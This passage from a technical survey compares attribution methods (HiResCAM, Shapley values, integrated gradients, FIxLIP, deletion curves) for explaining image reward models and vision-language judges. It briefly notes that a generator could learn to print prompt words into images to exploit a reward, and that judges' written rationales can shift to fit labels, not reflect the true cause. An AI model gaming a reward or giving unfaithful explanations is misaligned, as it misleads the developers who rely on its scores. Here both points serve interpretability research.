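Here Aᵏⱼ is the strength of feature k at position j. This formula is the existing method HiResCAM. Grad-CAM is the same except that it replaces the derivative at each position with the feature's average derivative over all positions. The two methods are identical if the next step in the network averages the features over the image.

Cai's ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives to account for some of the curvature, which requires one more backward pass. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with the classifier ResNet-50, it scored only slightly higher than Grad-CAM on a combined quality measure (78.77 versus 78.64). In a later comparison of classifiers, *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports identical results for the two methods on ImageNet.

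Neither approximation solves the saturation problem. With the four toy brightnesses as features, the linear formula gives (0, 0, 0, π), the same as gradient times input. The second derivatives at the fully bright image are all zero, so the correction changes nothing. A class activation map of a reward model therefore doesn't have the guarantees of Shapley values unless the score is close to linear between the chosen layer and the output.

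### Why two runs can differ

Random sampling can change a map even when the model, image and settings stay the same. With ten random orders of the toy regions, about one run in three gives one of b and c at least 0.7 and the other at most 0.3. Checking completeness can't reveal this error, because the marginal contributions along any order add up to the full difference, so the values from every run still add up to 2.

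The same thing happens with real models. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) ran KernelSHAP three times on one example from a dried-bean dataset and got different sets of top features, which it attributes mainly to the random choice of masks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found similar disagreement in several datasets. Two runs on the same rejected loan application shared none of their top three reasons. Comparing the sizes of the values could make runs look stable even when their rankings differed, and a confident prediction didn't guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single run as one draw from a distribution.

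Both studies used tabular data, not images. Hwang and colleagues also varied which data rows replaced missing features. A fixed black reference input removes that source of randomness, but the masks are still random.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of settings on three image classifiers, mostly with 49 regions. Their quality score is the classifier's average confidence when the least important pixels are removed first, minus its average confidence when the most important are removed first. With 50 random masks, KernelSHAP's calculation scored 6.8%, against 16.0% for RISE's simple averages. KernelSHAP's regression has 50 unknowns (49 weights and a constant), so 50 masks leave no extra data to average out the noise. With 400 masks, the scores were 22.3% and 22.9%. Given enough samples, how the image was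 divided mattered more than the attribution formula.

The exact Shapley values also depend on how the image is divided into regions. Suppose a high score needs one visible dog and the picture has two. With one region per dog, each region gets half of the credit. If the software splits the right dog into two regions, either of which is enough to show a dog, then any one of three regions can produce the high score, and each gets a third. The left dog's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the picture and the model are the same.

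Prabhakaran and colleagues tested KernelSHAP on three ImageNet classifiers with two segmentations, one into 50 superpixels (patches of similar colour) and a cruder one into dark and bright areas. In a deletion test, where a lower figure is better, the average class probability was 0.223 with superpixels and 0.406 with dark and bright areas. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) applied LIME to biological images in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* and found that the areas marked as relevant varied strongly between four superpixel segmentation methods.

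### Objects as players

Whole objects are a more natural choice of region for many pictures, and they keep the number of players small. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) introduces PixelSHAP, which finds objects with a detector, outlines them with a segmentation model and hides them in different combinations. PixelSHAP explains models that answer in text, so its payoff is the similarity between the answers for the altered and original images. With a reward model, the payoff can be the score itself. This is simpler, and it shows whether an object raises or lowers the score, while similarity shows only that the answer changed.

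Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP on photographs, each paired with a question about one object; GPT-4o chose both the photographs and the questions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, PixelSHAP ranked the intended object highest 67.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for choosing the most central object. In that test, PixelSHAP hid each object behind a rectangle but left overlapping neighbours visible. Hiding only the object's exact outline lowered the figure to 59.6%, and hiding the full rectangle, including any neighbours inside it, lowered it to 58.1%. The test measures whether the map matches the object a person would expect, not whether the map is faithful to the model.

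A map took between 15 and 74 seconds, depending on the model. To save time, PixelSHAP first hides each object alone and then adds a sample of combinations. Goldshmidt justifies this with a 92% correlation between single-object results and exact Shapley values, a figure from earlier work on text. But the correlation can be high even when hiding objects one at a time misses duplicates. In the toy reward, it is 0.82, although single occlusion misses half of the score.

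When the players are objects, the background stays visible in every copy, so for a reward model the values would divide the score difference between the full picture and the picture without its objects, leaving out whatever the background contributes. An object can also be too large a unit. If a person is one player, the map can't separate the effect of a deformed hand from that of an attractive face.

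Words can be players too. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to question words and image tokens together. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses only two players, the whole image and the whole text, so scoring all four combinations of shown and hidden inputs gives the exact Shapley values. For a reward model, hiding words changes the prompt, which may also change the arbitrary constant in the score.

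### One model, several Shapley values

The axioms determine how to divide a payoff, but whoever applies the method must still choose how to define the payoff when regions are missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this choice as often the most consequential one in the method. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several versions in use, all of which are Shapley values for the same model.

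When a single reference such as black replaces the hidden regions, each value measures how much a region adds to the score compared with that reference. Another version fills the hidden regions with content drawn at random from other images and averages the scores, so each value is relative to a typical image. In the toy example, if the hidden regions take random brightnesses between 0 and 1, the values are (0.25, 0.08, 0.08, 0). They add up to only 0.42 because a random toy image scores 1.58 on average.

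The conditional version fills hidden regions only with content that is consistent with the visible ones. It measures how much seeing a region improves a prediction of the score. Suppose d always has the same brightness as a in the training images. Seeing that d is bright then reveals that a is bright, so the two regions share the credit equally and the values become (0.125, 0.08, 0.08, 0.125). Region d gets this credit even though replacing its bright content with black would not change the score.

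Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features, where the conditional version gave non-zero values to the other seven. The conditional version also breaks down when the data are sparse. If no other training example shares any feature value with the case being explained, revealing any one feature identifies the case, so all features get equal credit. Image regions almost never repeat exactly, so a conditional payoff needs a generative model to fill in the missing content.

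They prefer a single reference input and prove a uniqueness result for it. *InstaSHAP* (2025) instead uses the conditional version, on the grounds that the alternatives overemphasise the model's formula at the expense of patterns in the data. For a developer who plans to train a generator against a reward, the formula usually matters more, because the generator can produce combinations that never occurred in the training images. A correlation between a and d would then offer no protection.

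### Is a fair share the right explanation?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that a fair division may not be the explanation a user wants. They cite social science research showing that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. In one of their examples, a beetle grows longer wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary.

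The picture of two dogs on a beach can have the same structure. Suppose the score is 1 if the sand and at least one dog are visible, and 0 otherwise. The sand gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each dog gets 1/6. Single occlusion gives the sand 1 and each dog 0, which shows more clearly that only the sand is indispensable but misleadingly suggests that the dogs don't matter at all. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* notes a related problem with selecting the top-ranked regions, since a region with a high average contribution may be redundant once another is visible.

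A Shapley value also doesn't show how to improve a score. Kumar and colleagues take the function 2 − (x − 1)², with an average input of 0 and an average output of 0. At x = 1 the Shapley value is 2, but the function is at its peak, so raising x would lower the output. Similarly, a positive Shapley value for a bright sky doesn't mean a brighter sky would score higher.

They also question the linearity axiom, because adding two games together has little meaning for most models. When a score is the product of several independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same share, whatever its size. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some irreducible set of features that guarantees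 the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases where a relevant feature gets zero. Rewards are continuous, so this definition of relevance applies only after someone sets a threshold, such as a score above 0.9.

Merrick and Taly proposed in 2019 that Shapley values be used to explain why the model gave this output rather than the output for a reference chosen to fit the user's question. To explain the effect of a deformed hand, a developer could use the same picture with a normal hand as the reference. All other regions get zero because they are identical in the two pictures. Kumar and colleagues accept that this makes the contrast explicit, but point out that if several regions differ, each value still averages over many images that mix regions from both pictures, and doesn't match the effect of any single change.

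In another reply, Frye and colleagues (2019) give up symmetry and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If one feature determines another, the cause always appears first and gets the credit for what they share. This would stop a redundant feature from changing the other features' shares. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends heavily on how much the user already knows about the causes. Two dogs in a generated picture have no causal order, so the method would still split their credit equally.

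## What should be explained: one score, or the preference between two images?

A developer can explain a visual reward model's score for one image, the difference between two images' scores, or the predicted probability that people prefer one image to the other. A single score has no natural zero and no rival category to compare it with. A classifier has both because it scores several categories for the same image. An attribution map can therefore show what separates "cat" from "dog", with zero at the point where the decision changes.

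### Constants and scale

Let R′(I, p) = R(I, p) + c(p), where c(p) is any number that depends only on the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves that R and R′ give the same Bradley–Terry preference probabilities. They also give the same maps under most methods:

- The gradients are equal, because c(p) doesn't depend on the image and its derivative is zero.
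- The occlusion drops are equal, because [R(I, p) + c(p)] − [R(Iⱼ, p) + c(p)] = R(I, p) − R(Iⱼ, p).
- The Shapley values of image regions are equal, because they average marginal contributions, which are also differences between two scores for the same prompt.

Adding a constant to every score changes the percentage of the score attributed to a region, but it doesn't change any preferences. Suppose a face has a Shapley value of 0.8 in an image that scores 2, so it appears to account for 40% of the score. Adding 2 to every score lowers this to 20%, subtracting 1 raises it to 80%, and subtracting 2 makes the percentage undefined because the score is zero. A percentage of R(I, p) − R(I₀, p) doesn't depend on the constant, but it depends on the reference input I₀ and can exceed 100% if other regions have negative values.

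Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every gradient, occlusion drop and Shapley value by the same number. The signs and the ranking of regions stay the same, but raw sizes are not comparable between models. A face that adds 3 points to an HPSv2 score doesn't necessarily matter more than one that adds 0.5 to an ImageReward score. Dividing each map by the spread of its model's scores across many images for the same prompt would make the comparison fairer.

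Rescaling also keeps the order of the images, and rewards with different values can train similar policies. But rescaling changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling all scores turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. If the probabilities match people's actual choices, the scale has a unit, because the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, log(P / (1 − P)).

### The gradient of a preference

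Write Δ = R(I₁, p) − R(I₂, p) for the gap, so that P = σ(Δ) is the probability that people prefer I₁. The derivative of σ is

dσ/dΔ = e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ))² = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))

If I₂ stays fixed, changing I₁ affects the gap only through R(I₁, p). The chain rule then gives

∂P/∂I₁ = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) · ∂R(I₁, p)/∂I₁

The gradient with respect to I₂ has the same factor, a minus sign and the gradient of R(I₂, p).

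| Gap Δ | Probability P | Factor σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

The factor is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change the pattern of the map, but it makes the values about 14 times smaller at a gap of 4 than at a gap of 0. The map is therefore faintest when the model is most confident, and if a developer averages such maps over many pairs, the pairs with nearly equal scores dominate the result.

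With occlusion, explaining the probability also changes the relative importance of regions. Suppose Δ = 4, and hiding one region lowers the score by 1 while hiding another lowers it by 4. The probability falls by 0.03 and 0.48, so the second region's effect is about 16 times the first's instead of 4 times. Taking the logarithm of P doesn't prevent the fading, because the factor becomes 1 − σ(Δ), which is only 0.018 at Δ = 4.

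Classifiers have the same problem. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the gradients of a classifier's probabilities vanish as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. They still recommend explaining probabilities in most cases (Grad-CAM is one exception), because two classifiers with identical probabilities can have very different gradients for their raw scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* demonstrates this by altering a network. For a photograph containing a soccer ball, the change strongly distorted the Grad-CAM maps of the raw scores but left the probabilities and their maps the same.

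That argument doesn't apply to a reward model, where the only arbitrary shift in the score depends on the prompt and doesn't change the image gradient. The score or the gap between the two scores is therefore the better target. Both have the same gradient with respect to I₁, and the gap also gives a map for I₂.

The formula assumes one score per image. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry rule is a special case of models that predict a distribution of scores. In a model such as HPSv3, which predicts a mean and a spread, an image region can change the preference probability by affecting either one. An attribution map for the mean leaves out effects on the spread, which need a separate map.

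### Compared with what?

In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation of a real-valued output needs a stated reference value. In their example, an auction's selling price is the higher of two bids, 1,100 and 900. If the price is explained relative to 0, each bidder gets roughly half of the credit. If it is explained relative to a base price of 1,000, the bidder who offered 1,100 gets all of it, because the other bidder would not have paid that much.

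To explain a score relative to a reference value, we have to change the reference input to an image with that score. Subtracting the reference value from the score alone doesn't change the map, because the value is a constant. Many images may have the required score. In the toy reward, (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) both score 1. If we ask why the fully bright image scores 2 rather than 1, the first reference gives all the credit to a, while the second splits it between b and c.

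Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several such inputs, which reduces the bias but takes more computation. One can also keep the original reference input and explain max(0, R − 1), the part of the score above 1. With black as the reference input, the Shapley values are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0), because the toy score exceeds 1 only if a and at least one of b and c are visible. Cutting off the lower part of the score can also introduce some bias.

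They also explained a network that predicts a person's age from a photograph, which resembles a reward model because both turn an image into one number. For a 96-year-old, all the facial features raised the prediction relative to a reference age of 10, but mainly the area around the eyes raised it relative to 80. A baby's hat mattered more as the reference age rose, possibly because it looked like white hair. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a distant reference can hide details that a nearby one reveals.

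For a reward model, the reference value should come from the same prompt, because the arbitrary constant can differ between prompts. A developer could use the median score of a generator's images for that prompt to explain why one image is better than usual, or the losing image's score to explain why an image won a comparison.

### Why the losing image makes a poor reference input

The losing image can also serve as the reference input. By completeness, the attributions then add up to exactly R(I₁, p) − R(I₂, p). This works if the two images are identical except for one hand. But two generated images of a dog on a beach may show the dog on opposite sides, and the methods compare whatever is at the same position in each image. Integrated gradients uses blends of the two images, in which both dogs are partly transparent, while Shapley values use images that combine regions from both and may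 contain two dogs or none.

Suppose an image has a left region x and a right region y, each set to 1 if it contains a dog and 0 if not, and the reward is R = max(x, y). The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1, so there is no difference in reward to explain. With (0, 1) as the reference input, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (0.5, −0.5) for the image (1, 0). This attribution map makes the left region look like a strength and the right region look like a weakness, although the images differ only in the dog's position, which doesn't affect the reward.

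Explaining both images against the same neutral reference input avoids this:

R(I₁, p) − R(I₂, p) = Σᵢ φᵢ(I₁) − Σⱼ φⱼ(I₂)

The score of the reference input cancels when one image's score is subtracted from the other's. With a black reference, each dog gets 1 and the gap is 1 − 1 = 0. In real pictures, a developer can add up the attributions within each object and compare matching objects, even if they are in different places. Suppose the dog contributes 3 in both pictures, the sky contributes 1 in I₁ and 0.5 in I₂, and I₂ also has a deformed hand that contributes −0.5. The gap is 4 − 3 = 1, and the sky and the hand each account for half of it. These contributions still depend on the choice of neutral reference.

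An exact division of the reward gap between two answers can still poorly predict what would change the gap. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) divided this gap among the layers of text reward models. The last step in such a model is linear, r = w · h + b, so each layer has a definite contribution and the constant b cancels from the gap. The paper then swapped layers' activity between the two answers and measured the change in reward. Over about 695 pairs per model, the average rank correlation between contributions and measured effects was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. This isn't a direct test of attribution maps, because it divided the gap among layers rather than parts of the input.

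*RewardExplainer* (2026), also for text, describes in words how the higher-scoring answer differs from the lower-scoring one. It checks each difference by adding it to an answer or removing it from one, then recording the change in reward.

### Which word does a region match?

PickScore and HPSv2 merge all the words of the prompt into one text vector, and a first-order map gives only one number per region. For "a dog beside a red ball", the map may highlight the dog and the ball, but it would look the same if the model had matched the ball to "dog".

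Showing the match requires a number for each pair of region and word. One way to get it is to measure how much the effect of hiding region i changes when word j is hidden too:

[R(I, p) − R(I₋ᵢ, p)] − [R(I, p₋ⱼ) − R(I₋ᵢ, p₋ⱼ)]

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive a gradient version. They start from the same kind of double difference for the whole input, with a black image I₀ and a prompt p₀ made of padding tokens. For a CLIP-type reward it can be factored:

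R(I, p) − R(I₀, p) − R(I, p₀) + R(I₀, p₀) = T · (E_img(I) − E_img(I₀)) · (E_txt(p) − E_txt(p₀))

Each bracket is the change in one encoder's output along a straight line from its reference to its input. As in integrated gradients, this change equals the average derivative along the line times the change in the input. Multiplying the two brackets out gives one term for each pair of image feature i and text feature j:

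Aᵢⱼ = T · (Iᵢ − I₀ᵢ) · (Σₖ Jₖᵢ Kₖⱼ) · (pⱼ − p₀ⱼ)

Here Jₖᵢ and Kₖⱼ are the average derivatives of entry k of the image and text vectors, and pⱼ is one entry in the numerical form of the prompt. Summing the terms for each patch-token pair gives a table of patches by tokens.

The table's entries add up to the double difference, up to numerical integration error. Moeller and colleagues treat this sum as an approximation to the similarity, which requires the other three scores to be near zero. A reward model's scores for a black image or an empty prompt may be far from zero, so the double difference is the safer quantity to explain. The prompt's constant also cancels in the double difference, because each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

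Moeller and colleagues tested the method on CLIP models. They checked whether the patch with the highest attribution for an object's name in the caption fell inside the human-drawn box around that object. On about 3,500 pairs from the COCO photograph collection, using OpenAI's CLIP, it did 79.0% of the time for their method and 54.6% for a second-order version of Grad-CAM. Their method also did better on a deletion test, which doesn't rely on human boxes. The area under the similarity curve was 16.33, compared with 20.25 for the best rival and 20.47 for random deletion (lower is better).

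When a picture contained two named objects, the attribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. CLIP can therefore penalise a mismatch, though not consistently. About half of the worst failures involved things that usually appear together, such as the contents of a bathroom.

Training also affects how well a model matches words to regions. A CLIP model trained on the LAION collection scored 63.3% on the box test, and 83.2% after fine-tuning on COCO captions. PickScore and HPSv2 were fine-tuned on preferences instead, so these figures don't show how well those two models would do.

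The derivation requires separate encoders, so it does not apply to ImageReward or HPSv3. Moeller and colleagues computed their attributions at a late hidden layer, where each patch's features already include information from other patches, so the attributed locations are approximate.

Word-by-word tables also help to explain a preference. Subtracting the total of the table for I₂ from the total for I₁ gives

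[R(I₁, p) − R(I₂, p)] − [R(I₁, p₀) − R(I₂, p₀)]

This is the gap under the prompt minus the gap under an empty prompt. The table therefore shows which words contributed to the prompt-dependent part of the preference, and the images don't have to line up. Explaining any preference that remains under the empty prompt, such as a general bias toward bright colours, requires an ordinary image map.

### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

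*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) computes pair values by hiding image patches and words instead of using gradients. The Banzhaf and Shapley values both come from game theory and average the marginal contribution of a player, here a patch or word. The Banzhaf value averages it over all sets of other players with equal weight, while the Shapley value averages it over all orders in which the players can be added. The weighted Banzhaf value includes each player with probability q.

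Their method, FIxLIP, fits a simple model to the scores of partly hidden inputs. For a set M of visible patches and words, the predicted score is

v̂(M) = e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

The first sum covers the visible tokens and the second covers pairs of them. The fit minimises the average squared error over random masks. Setting q above 0.5 leaves more of the input visible, which keeps the masked copies closer to normal images and prompts.

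The pair terms can represent the duplicate evidence in the toy reward. When b and c are either black or fully bright, min(1, b + c) equals b + c − bc, so each region gets 1 and the pair gets −1. Adding q times a region's pair terms to its own value produces an ordinary map. For b, this gives 1 − q, the same value that random masking gives. Banzhaf values don't satisfy completeness, so the map's values may not add up to the difference in score.

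The 196 patches and 30 text tokens in a CLIP model form 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP reduces the computation by encoding masked images and masked prompts separately and then combining them, so 1,000 of each require only 2,000 encodings but provide a million scores. This made model inference more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about 5 times faster. A reward model with cross-attention can't use this method because it has to process each combination separately.

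Baniecki and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell objects apart by combining four ImageNet pictures into one image and naming up to four of the objects in the prompt. They expected attribution to be positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and the other pictures, and they measured the share of total attribution that had the expected sign. The table shows averages over 500 inputs for a CLIP model. Random attributions would score 0.25.

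| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, weighted Banzhaf (q = 0.7) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.92 |

A first-order map can't change from word to word, so Grad-ECLIP and Shapley values were bound to do badly with four objects. The insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 COCO inputs are more informative about faithfulness, and FIxLIP did better on them than Moeller and colleagues' gradient method. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to FIxLIP's terms for single tokens and for pairs within the image or within the text, which the gradient method leaves out. The gradient method therefore seems better suited to matching words with regions, and FIxLIP to dividing up the whole score.

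In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary map would have highlighted the patch without showing which word it matched. The same check would be useful for a reward model, since a generator could learn to print words from the prompt in its images. Hiding words can change the arbitrary constant in a reward, but in this fit the constant affects only the values for words and pairs of words, not those for regions or region–word pairs.

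### Judges that write before they score

Some vision-language judges write an assessment and then give a score or name a winner, so the developer has to choose which output to explain. For a numerical score, a good target is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of the chosen score alone is ambiguous because it falls whether the judge moves towards a higher score or a lower one. For a judge that compares two images, the target can be the log-odds of "A" against "B".

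The choice also depends on how the judge was trained. Su and colleagues prompted UnifiedReward-Think, which was trained only on pairwise comparisons, to rate single images. On preference data, its ratings were less accurate than plain CLIP similarity. It makes little sense to explain a single rating from such a model, so the preference is the better thing to explain.

The image can affect the score both directly and through the written assessment. Suppose a judge writes that a hand has six fingers and gives a low score. If a developer hides the hand but keeps the text, the score may stay low because the text still mentions the flaw. This test measures only the hand's direct effect on the scoring step. Generating a new assessment for the altered image measures the total effect, but the wording varies between runs, so each region needs several runs.

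*Tracing the Evidence* follows the indirect routes without generating new text. The method, VTRACE, estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token and puts these numbers in a table W. The powers of W contain the contributions along routes of two steps, three steps and so on, and a closed formula adds them all up:

γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (1 − γW)⁻¹ − 1

Here 1 is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight of longer routes. In a picture of an officer, the cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st along the strongest route and 2nd when all routes were included. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, leaving out the indirect routes lowered the insertion score for image patches from 0.631 to 0.578. But VTRACE keeps only positive contributions to the likelihood of the text, so it can't show which regions lower a reward.

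The indirect route may matter less for judging image quality. Li and Nishida (2026), in *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, studied models that describe a picture's quality before rating it. Across six datasets, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.801 with human ratings when the model had the picture, and 0.737 when it had only its own description. The description therefore contained much of the relevant information, but when the picture was available, the attention values indicated that the rating depended almost entirely on image tokens. This suggests that for such models, an image map with the text held fixed captures most of what determines the rating.

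The written assessment is weak evidence of what caused the score. *Joint Reward Modeling* describes training data in which a model receives a quality score and writes a critique to justify it.

The template in *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests pointing out obvious flaws, such as a distorted face, for a score of 2 out of 4. In *RationalRewards* (2026), the model that writes the training explanations is given the human preference as a hint. A second query then checks whether the preference can be recovered from the explanation alone. Passing this check shows that the explanation agrees with the preference, but not that the stated reasons produced it.

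Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested language models that compare text summaries. They kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels attributing each one to a kind of system. The models' explanations shifted to fit the labels, and the tests also measured this shift in cases where the verdict stayed the same.

*Journey Before Destination* (2025) has another model check each written statement about an image against the image itself. This can catch a judge describing a sixth finger that isn't there. But a true statement about a hand may still have had no effect on the score, and testing this requires changing the hand and scoring the image again.

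## How can maps from different methods be compared?

Two methods can produce different maps for the same image and score, and looking at the maps doesn't show which one to trust. Researchers check whether the maps agree with each other, whether changing the highlighted regions changes the model's output, and whether those regions match an area someone marked in advance. They have made nearly all of these comparisons, including the ones below, on image classifiers rather than reward models.

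A small artificial reward shows how the measures work. It scores a picture for the prompt "a hand holding a cup", and the picture is divided into five regions of equal size. Each region adds a fixed amount to the score, and a blacked-out region adds nothing. The deformed hand lowers the score by 0.6. The whole picture scores 1 and an all-black picture scores 0. Map A gives every region its true contribution, while map B comes from an unreliable method.

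| | Face | Hand | Cup | Sky | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Map B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

### Agreement between maps

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead, and Krishna and colleagues wrote formulas for these comparisons.

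Write T_A and T_B for the k regions with the largest absolute values in each map. Top-k overlap is the share of regions that the two sets have in common:

|T_A ∩ T_B| / k

Sign agreement is stricter. It counts a shared region only if both maps give it the same sign, and again divides by k. Spearman rank correlation compares the complete order of all n regions:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between region i's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

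With k = 3, map A's top regions are the face, hand and cup, and map B's are the hand, face and sky, so the overlap is 2/3. Sign agreement is only 1/3 because the deformed hand raises the score in one map and lowers it in the other. The rank correlation is 0.8 if we rank by absolute value and −0.1 if we keep the signs. Ignoring the signs would therefore make the maps seem to agree strongly, despite their opposite attributions for the hand.

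Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between attribution methods on ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet-18. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a sign agreement of 0.92. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. But LIME and KernelSHAP ranked segments of the image, while the other two methods ranked single pixels, whose order is much noisier. Adding up the pixel values within each segment before ranking would have made the two results easier to compare.

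Methods also disagree on newer convolutional networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) computed the Pearson correlation between maps from different methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The average was 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for the more recent ConvNeXt-tiny.

High agreement doesn't show that either map is right. With mid-grey filling, LIME and random masking agree perfectly on the toy reward of the earlier sections, because both give every region zero. Methods can also disagree without either having failed, since they may measure different things. Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting maps. In 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements in an online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

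### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests a map against the model itself. Starting from the original image, we replace regions with the reference input one at a time, beginning with the highest value in the map, and score the image after each step. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly. Insertion starts from the reference input or a blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. The area under the curve reduces each test to one number:

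AUC = (1/n) Σₖ (sₖ + sₖ₊₁) / 2, for k = 0 to n − 1

where sₖ is the score after k steps. A low area is better for deletion and a high area is better for insertion.

Map A removes the face, cup, sky, wall and hand in that order. The scores are 1, 0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6 and 0, and the area is −0.16. Map B removes the hand first, which raises the score. Its scores are 1, 1.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the area is 0.68. Random orders give an average area of 0.5 for this reward, so map B does worse than chance.

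The removal order has to take the signs into account. Sorting map A by absolute value would remove the hand second and raise the area to 0.34, even though the map is exactly right.

### Curves for a score without a fixed range

A classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so its deletion curves are easy to average over images. A reward has an arbitrary constant and scale. Adding 5 to every score in the example would change the two areas to 4.84 and 5.68, and the maps would look almost equally good. Rescaling each curve removes this problem:

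sₖ = (R(Iₖ, p) − R(I₀, p)) / (R(I, p) − R(I₀, p))

Here Iₖ is the image after k steps and I₀ is the reference input. The deletion curve now starts at 1 and ends at 0 for every image, and neither the constant nor the scale affects it. It can still leave that range in between, as map A's curve does when it falls below zero while the deformed hand is still visible.

The formula becomes unreliable when an image and its reference have similar scores. An image that scores 0.05 above its reference gets 40 times the weight of one that scores 2 above it, and if the reference scores higher than the image, the curve flips. It is safer to subtract the area for random orders from the area for the map, average this difference over all images, and only then divide by the typical spread of the model's scores.

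Another option is to plot σ(R(Iₖ, p) − R(I, p)), the predicted probability that people prefer the altered image to the original. This has a fixed range and a clear meaning, but it compresses large effects, so reward drops of 4 and 8 look almost the same on the curve.

### How the deletion test favours some methods

Occlusion and the deletion test both hide patches and score the result. If they use the same patches and the same filling, the patch that occlusion ranks first is the one whose removal lowers the score most, so no other map can produce a steeper initial drop in the deletion curve. This advantage comes from the design of the test. A map made with blur may correctly describe the effect of blurring and still do badly when the test fills regions with black.

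Deletion is also subject to missingness bias, because blacked-out images are unfamiliar to the model. Nieradzik and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence fluctuated along the curve, and suggested that the network may treat the altered pixels as an extra object. In one of their examples, deletion and insertion ranked different variants of integrated gradients first for the same image and classifier.

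Their alternative avoids large changes. They shift every pixel by the same small amount, each in the direction that most damages the classifier's answer, and then undo the shifts in the order given by the map. SmoothGrad scored best of 16 attribution methods tested across 15 combinations of dataset and network. But this test has its own bias, which should favor methods that average gradients, as SmoothGrad does. A shift of size ε at pixel i changes the output by about ε|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient, so the ideal ranking is close to a ranking by absolute gradient.

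Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) dealt with the unfamiliar images by retraining, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trained a new classifier on the modified training images and measured how far accuracy fell on the modified test images. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. The exceptions were VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradient over such copies.

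However, retraining tests a new model instead of the one the map explains. If the original model relies on one of two equally informative regions, the new model can learn to use the other after that region is removed, and accuracy will hardly fall even though the map was correct. Retraining a large reward model for every method would also take a lot of compute.

### Localisation

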